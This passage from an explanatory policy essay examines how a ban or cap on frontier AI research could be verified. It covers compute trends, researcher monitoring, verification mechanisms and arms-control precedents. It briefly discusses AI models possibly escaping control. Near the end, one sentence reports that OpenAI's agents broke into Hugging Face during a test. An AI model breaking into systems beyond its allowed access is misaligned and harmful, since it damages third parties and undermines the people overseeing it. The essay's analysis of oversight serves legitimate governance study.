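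Barnett works at the same institute as Scher, and his result supports the institute's argument that limits on compute are not enough. But he used mostly published figures, which other researchers can check. He left out failed experiments, so the teams used more compute than he counted, though researchers short of chips would probably waste less. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies, which may need more or less compute.

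The compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the chips roughly doubled. If these trends continued, developing a typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might be able to find.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports findings that are more encouraging for verification. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations brought modest gains that did not grow with model size.

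Two innovations mattered more at larger scale. One was replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together they account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was more than 300-fold at the scale used in 2023. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had about 29 million weights and modern ones have hundreds of billions.

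An important AI method may look ordinary in a small experiment, so that researchers need large training runs to recognise it. If so, a secret project would either have little idea which discoveries mattered or have to use enough chips to risk attracting attention.

The two studies are compatible, because inventing a method can take little compute even if proving its value takes a lot. But the transformer suggests that compute limits may not stop discovery. It gained more from scale than any other innovation in the study, yet its inventors developed it on eight chips, and it was already much better than the LSTM in small models. A small hidden group would probably progress slowly, but inspectors could not assume that it would make no progress.

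### How many people would need watching

Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them at top AI companies. They started with the 2,708 contributors that six developers had listed for their models, then raised the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. They think only hundreds of these people are critical to frontier development, based partly on an interview in which the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very expensive supply of compute.

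About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and up to tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of how many people are relevant to frontier research. A list of company staff would be a good guide to who could improve today's methods, but it would not reliably identify who might invent a different kind of AI, because a few people with ordinary computers could attempt that.

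A ban would also reduce the number of people doing the work. Scher expects prison sentences, social stigma and the loss of investment to cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, an estimate he calls speculative. If the same proportion of the 5,000 company researchers carried on, 50 to 500 would remain, which might include enough of the critical people to matter. But they would have far fewer chips and no large company supporting them.

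Researchers at companies and universities would probably be more likely to obey a ban on AI research than those working for governments. Most people obey the law, but a scientist in a secret state project might be following orders and have little fear of prosecution. The Soviet government ran its own biological weapons programme and expanded it after the Biological Weapons Convention banned such programmes.

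### The 28 mechanisms

Scher divides the mechanisms into four groups: eight for secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. He ranked them informally and did not rate each one's effect on privacy, so the privacy entries in the table are an interpretation.

| Group | Example | What it could show | Cost in privacy | Readiness |
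|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblower channels | That a hidden project exists | Low | Ready |
| Secret projects | Interviews with researchers | Whether a person's account of their work is plausible | Moderate | Ready |
| Declared organisations | Full-time auditors | Whether daily work matches what the organisation declared | High | Used in nuclear power, not in AI |
| Declared organisations | Code review by AI | Whether code contains a new training method | Moderate, if inspectors see only the findings | Needs development |
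| Declared chips | Review of training runs | Whether a run uses a method that nobody has approved | Moderate | Needs research |
| Declared chips | Monitoring of prompts and answers | Whether a model is helping with banned research | High | Companies do this for other purposes, without outside proof |
| Preventing spread | Better security for models and methods | Little directly, but fewer people could break the ban | Low | Partly available; unlikely to stop a capable state |

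Whistleblowers could reveal a project that satellites would not detect. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The model for auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

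An AI system could review a company's code and report only that it contained, for example, a new training algorithm, without showing the code to a foreign inspector. Both sides would have to trust the system's judgement and be sure that it had reviewed everything. Reviewing training runs could also stop people from using a banned discovery on the largest computers, even if inspectors never learned who had made it.

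Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks would be best at monitoring declared organisations. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem because checks on declared chips do not detect undeclared ones.

The most technical mechanisms are also the least ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of those they had studied needed years of development, although giving inspectors physical access could often make up for missing technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, still found that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more testing.

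Challenge inspections within 24 hours are one of the draft treaty's most important checks, but they would be weakened by the requirement that the Executive Council approve them by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself, which no single government can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher's later paper suggests that an international judge could approve searches, which would be a clear improvement if the two governments accepted it.

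### When AI systems do the research

It is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for banned research. Scher and colleagues thought this difficulty was manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence.

That assumption has quickly become outdated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and Help Net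 Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Both companies made these measurements themselves and have a commercial interest in impressive results. Even figures half as large would weaken any plan that relies on monitoring people. Inspectors cannot track an AI system through employment records or career interviews, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies of it. According to Scher, most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but it will need only compute if AI systems become good enough at it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips.

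Automating AI research would make some checks easier to accept, because recording everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a scientist does. However, many of these records would contain private requests from users who had nothing to do with AI research.

Governments could also try to stop developers from making models that can do such research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. This would have been more useful a few years ago, because models with strong programming skills already exist. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. There is also no way yet to establish an upper limit on what a given model can do.

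### Secrecy and surveillance

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will settle whether compliance can be verified. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. Measures to protect secrets during inspections would leave doubt about compliance. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer things they were not meant to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

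Verifying a ban on AI research would require more intrusive inspections than verifying limits on training runs. To check a declared training run, inspectors mainly need records of how the chips were used. To check research, they would need to see code, experiment logs and plans, which are among AI companies' most closely guarded secrets. Automated review would expose less of this material to inspectors, but only if the governments involved trusted the software.

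In 1963, Washington and Moscow argued over the number of yearly inspections. Each number they proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley also points out that none came from a technical expert. That judgement is unusually difficult for superintelligence. Anyone who believes that a single hidden success could kill everyone will want near certainty, but also has the most reason to prefer imperfect checks to none. A government that expects a lasting advantage from building superintelligence first has little reason to accept strict or imperfect checks, because, as Daley says, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

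The checks would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. *Article IX* of the earlier version of the treaty would let inspectors monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked lawfully in neighbouring fields. The November 2025 draft limits this monitoring to employment status. Scher adds that governments could misuse some mechanisms to suppress legitimate research.

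In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up work on verification technology, but they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the drawbacks. They also warn against creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Their position is reasonable for a government undecided about a ban, because verification technology takes years to develop and would also help to verify weaker agreements.

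Existing oversight is far less intrusive than a research ban would require. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the White House accord of September 2026 does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The draft treaty would place auditors supplied by the United States and China inside selected organisations, including some that had given up frontier research.

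## What made some agreements hold, and how AI compares

The table compares the main cases by where each agreement drew its line and what happened afterwards.

| Agreement or rule | Where it draws the line | Did research continue? | Did the restriction hold? | Could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose | Yes | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | No inspections |
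| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose, with limits on quantity | Yes, with some delays | Mostly, but Syria broke it | Yes, at declared sites |
| Nuclear test bans | A physical event | Yes, except research that needed explosions | Largely, though the 1996 treaty is not in force | Yes, from outside, except for very small explosions |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Stage of work | Yes, in laboratories | Until 2002, with one clear Soviet violation | By satellite, outdoors only |
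| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Finished weapons, with safeguards on material | Yes | Mostly, but Iraq cheated and North Korea left | Material yes, bomb design hardly |
| UN limits on Iraq | Named subjects, whatever the purpose | Most nuclear research became unlawful | Largely | Inspectors had wide access but could not prove that nothing was hidden |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Listed experiments and equipment | Yes, within limits | Until a year after the United States withdrew | Centrifuges yes, computer models hardly |
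| American rules on pathogen research | Expected result | Mostly | As far as anyone knows | Mainly through signed statements |
| 1971 drug convention | Licensed research exempt | Psychedelic research nearly stopped, mostly for other reasons | Not against recreational use | Each government checks its own scientists |
| Whaling convention | Research exempt if a government permits it | Yes | Japan used the exemption for large catches | Yes, but a court ruled only in 2014 |
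| Ocean fertilisation rules | Each experiment assessed | Open-ocean iron experiments stopped, for several possible reasons | One company ignored them in 2012 | Each government checks its own projects |
| Blinding-laser protocol | What the weapon is designed for | Yes | So far | No inspections |

Neither the kind of line an agreement draws nor the strength of its checks explains which agreements held. The Biological Weapons Convention and the blinding-laser protocol both define what they ban by its purpose, and neither has inspections, but only the first is known to have failed badly. The agreement with Iran collapsed even though inspectors could measure most of what Iran had promised. Political scientists have looked for other explanations in the technology itself, the risks of inspection and how much governments want the weapon.

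### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to get closer when the two versions look alike, but close inspection is dangerous when the technology is widely used, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail.

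Nuclear material fits the theory well. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so only inspectors can check which it is making. But nuclear plants are separate from other industries and most military forces, so governments could admit inspectors without revealing much else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology.

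The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test for Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because almost every country has joined it even though biotechnology is in the dead zone. They count the treaty as support because it has such serious verification problems. They are partly right, since the theory explains why the inspection protocol failed in 2001, but it does not explain why governments signed the treaty without inspections. The theory would also be hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one counted as confirmation.

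They predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control military AI. The software in a military system may look much like civilian software, and inspectors who could read it might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be acceptable if a drone attacked the wrong target, but it would be useless against a system that could destroy humanity.

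The prediction also goes beyond their evidence, which leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons or are components of them, such as electricity and microprocessors. Much military AI is of that kind. The prediction also does not apply directly to a limit on large training runs, because such a limit treats civilian and military runs alike. Inspectors would not need to tell them apart, just as a seismologist does not need to know whether an explosion was for digging a harbour.

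That solution also means giving up civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mention a similar option from the years between the world wars. The great powers could have made secret preparations for mechanised warfare much easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries too.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

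Coe and Vaynman accept that a government can nearly always prove its compliance by letting inspectors see enough. The trouble is that the inspectors may learn how to defeat it. They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. If the first state stays closed to inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having an agreement, and is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state gains by becoming armed rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of future gains. The left side is the expected loss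 from cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

In an invented example that leaves out δ, suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. Cheating is then worth 3. If the other state detects 20 per cent of unfinished attempts, the expected loss is 2.8, so the first state cheats. At 30 per cent, the loss is 3.7, so the first state complies. Inspections can raise the detection rate, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking.

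Iraq in the 1990s is a clear example of how inspections can threaten a government's security. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed his weapons programmes, which also handled his personal safety. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspections even if it had no weapons to hide.

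Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security, is doubtful because Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002 and the United States still invaded a few months later. However, US officials could say that the inspectors had still not seen everything.

In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators settled on access to fewer places. One device could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

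The theory explains why states refuse inspections better than it explains what they do after agreeing to them. It does not explain why the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, who accepted challenge inspections, have never requested one, or why the United States left the Iran agreement while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. It does explain why inspectors had much better access to Iran's civilian nuclear plants than to its military bases, where a visitor might have gathered information for an air strike.

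The missile detector is an encouraging precedent for AI. Equipment that showed whether a group of chips was training a large model, without revealing the code, would do a similar job. Research is harder to check this way, because the evidence of compliance is the code and plans that developers want to keep secret.

The model also shows a limit to what inspection can achieve. If G in the example were 200, cheating would be worth 19, while even certain detection would mean a loss of only 10. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would be in that position, and better inspections alone would not stop it. It would have to receive a much larger reward for compliance, or come to believe that superintelligence would be as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else.

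### How much governments want the weapon

Lamberth and Scharre first ask whether states want a restriction, weighing a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. They then ask whether the restriction is feasible, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey and verify it, and how many countries must agree.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that "are not especially valuable". They illustrate this by comparing chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, but governments have banned chemical weapons almost everywhere and kept nuclear ones.

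The nuclear test bans fit this pattern less well, because several governments that regard nuclear weapons as essential have stopped testing them. The United States was able to stop because it had already learned so much from its 1,030 tests. Whether a ban holds may therefore depend more on the value of the forbidden activity than on the value of the weapon. A cap on AI training would similarly do the least harm to the country that already had the best models and could keep using them. Countries behind it might object, as the Soviet government did in 1946 when the United States proposed to stop everyone else's research on atomic bombs.

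The theory's main weakness is that a weapon's value is hard to measure independently. Once states have given one up, observers can easily conclude that it was never very useful.

The theory's account of feasibility is more helpful. Simple bans have generally survived wartime better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and rules that people can break by accident are fragile. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon ended. The risk of accidental violations is a reason to limit AI by compute rather than by ability, because a company might train a model with a forbidden ability by mistake but is unlikely to use 10^24 FLOP by mistake.

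Agreements are also easier when few countries have to take part, as in the Cold War. The United States and China lead frontier AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of the largest training runs. It would cover much less of the research, which people can do almost anywhere.

Politics deserves more weight than any of these theories gives it. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty won support from people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the other side. An AI agreement might likewise need support from people who fear extinction, people who fear unemployment and officials who think a pause would preserve their country's lead.

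Politics can also end an agreement that has been working. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), although the missiles were no harder to count than before.

However, a War on the Rocks article finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, because uncertainty about a rival gives a government a reason to hedge or take a calculated risk. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must at least be willing to consider a deal before the question of how to enforce one arises.

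### When the experiment is also the product

For both nuclear and chemical weapons, a government can control the materials needed for the weapon and leave at least some research free. Designers learn from a nuclear test whether their weapon works, but the test destroys it, and they need more plutonium or uranium to build another. A chemist who makes a gram of nerve agent likewise learns a great deal without coming close to a military stockpile.

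At the frontier of AI, there are few steps between the experiment and the product that an agreement could restrict. The full-size training run that shows developers what a new method can do also produces the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can use the model. A rule that banned the product but allowed the experiment would therefore not prevent developers from making a usable model.

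Experiments on viruses are the closest parallel to AI research. A virologist who wants to know whether a virus can spread through the air may have to create one that does. An AI model's weights, like viruses, are also easy to copy. Inspectors could verify that the chemicals Syria had declared were destroyed, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Any restriction on a dangerous model therefore has to take effect before anyone finishes training it.

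Much of AI research falls outside the argument. A scientist who studies an existing model, or tests an idea on a small one, produces nothing dangerous. Even after a large training run, developers usually have to refine the model, and they need many chips to offer it to the public. But a model can cause harm without being public, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

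### Three ways to separate research from the product

Scale is the most practical basis for a limit. Like a ban on nuclear explosions, a cap on training compute depends on something measurable rather than on anyone's motives. It also leaves small experiments unrestricted.

But better methods would weaken the cap. The governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 within two years, less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Each reduction would also prohibit more university research. Methods would probably improve more slowly under the cap, so the cap could last for years, but probably not for decades without some restriction on research.

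Exempting specific applications would protect much useful science. An inspector can see that a model trained only on medical scans will not learn to write computer viruses, and copies of such a narrow model do little harm even if they spread. The exemption should depend on the training data rather than the developer's stated purpose, because governments could easily describe something else as research under the whaling convention.

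Methods are harder to exempt than models, because an improvement invented for medical scans may also work in a general-purpose model. The exemption is also weaker when a hospital adapts a general-purpose model, because the original abilities may remain. The exemption can spare many legitimate projects, but it does not solve the problem of algorithmic progress.

Governments could instead allow training but control the release of models. A developer would keep a model's weights in a secure facility, as a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus, and outside scientists could study the model there. This would permit far more research than a cap on training. But a thief would only need to copy the weights once, and no government could recall a model after thousands of people had downloaded it.

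Controls on release also don't restrict how the owner uses a model. A company or an army could use an unreleased model to attack computers or develop its successor. These controls are useful against misuse by the public, but weak against a race between governments and almost irrelevant if the model itself might escape. They would work best on models that inspectors had reason to think were well below the dangerous level, which again requires a limit on what anyone may train.

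### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) think it is a mistake to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons, they say, need scarce, expensive components that are hard to move, and governments agreed on the aim of stopping their spread. In their view, the cost of advanced AI is falling, people disagree about what "safe" AI means, and governments would refuse to give inspectors the access they needed to models and code. They also argue that a treaty would restrain the United States while authoritarian countries ignored it, so America should try to stay ahead.

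Wide access to AI and disagreement over values are real obstacles to an agreement, although countries could limit compute without agreeing on what a fair chatbot is. The argument that AI is getting cheaper mixes two trends. Matching last year's best model is getting cheaper, but building the best one still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Agreements have sometimes bound illiberal nations. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify, but it accepted inspectors and gave up its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. This record suggests that democracies should not rely on promises they can't check.

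The comparison with nuclear technology may fit only part of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that rules like those for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI posed serious risks, required substantial resources and depended on physical assets that governments could monitor. If AI was very risky but widely accessible, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model.

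Frontier training runs meet the conditions that helped nuclear agreements hold reasonably well, because they need enormous data centres and chips from very few manufacturers. Research on better methods is more like genetic engineering, since small teams can often do it with modest equipment. Controlling all of AI as strictly as plutonium would burden harmless work. Frontier training is the part a government could control most easily, and it would neglect that part if it treated all of AI like a laboratory technique.

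Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical agencies help their members use these technologies peacefully, which gives countries a reason to join. Under either approach, an AI agreement could similarly offer poorer countries medical or scientific models. Letting them use a model over the internet would be safer than handing over the weights, because a country that left the agreement could keep the weights.

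The law professor Lee Jae-min (2026) observes in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that nuclear weapons rarely entered daily life, whereas people already use AI to write and organise information. This makes restrictions on AI more costly and less popular. He thinks emergency measures such as the planned channel between Washington and Beijing may be the most that countries can agree on for now.

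### Law that already applies

Some lawyers think the debate pays too much attention to new treaties. An article on Just Security, a website about law and security, argues that existing rules already apply to states' conduct. Due diligence standards can show what a government should do to prevent harm from AI. The principle of non-intervention forbids governments to use AI to interfere in another country's elections. Human rights law adds a minimum standard that, the article suggests, need not stifle innovation.

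Silja Vöneky, an international lawyer in Freiburg, argues that human rights law also requires governments to reduce massive risks, even when the probability is low or unclear. States must protect the right to life as well as avoid violating it themselves. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she says governments should also settle who pays if an AI model causes deaths across borders.

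Existing law already applies, and it does not ban any research. But the "due diligence" standard does not specify how large a model a company may train, and the Just Security article concedes that international law has few means of enforcement. Liability might make companies more careful about accidents they could survive, but it would not deter anyone from taking a risk that could leave no one alive to sue or be sued.

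Vöneky thinks existing law is not enough and wants states to start negotiating treaties. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) also calls for urgent legal efforts. Vöneky considers the nuclear agency an important model and adds the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties agreed to keep the continent free of military activity and open to peaceful research. They can inspect one another's research stations without notice.

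The Antarctic Treaty shows that rivals can protect research and inspect it at the same time. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this was possible because a visitor to a polar research station is unlikely to learn much that would help in a war. Inspectors could learn a great deal of military value at a leading AI laboratory.
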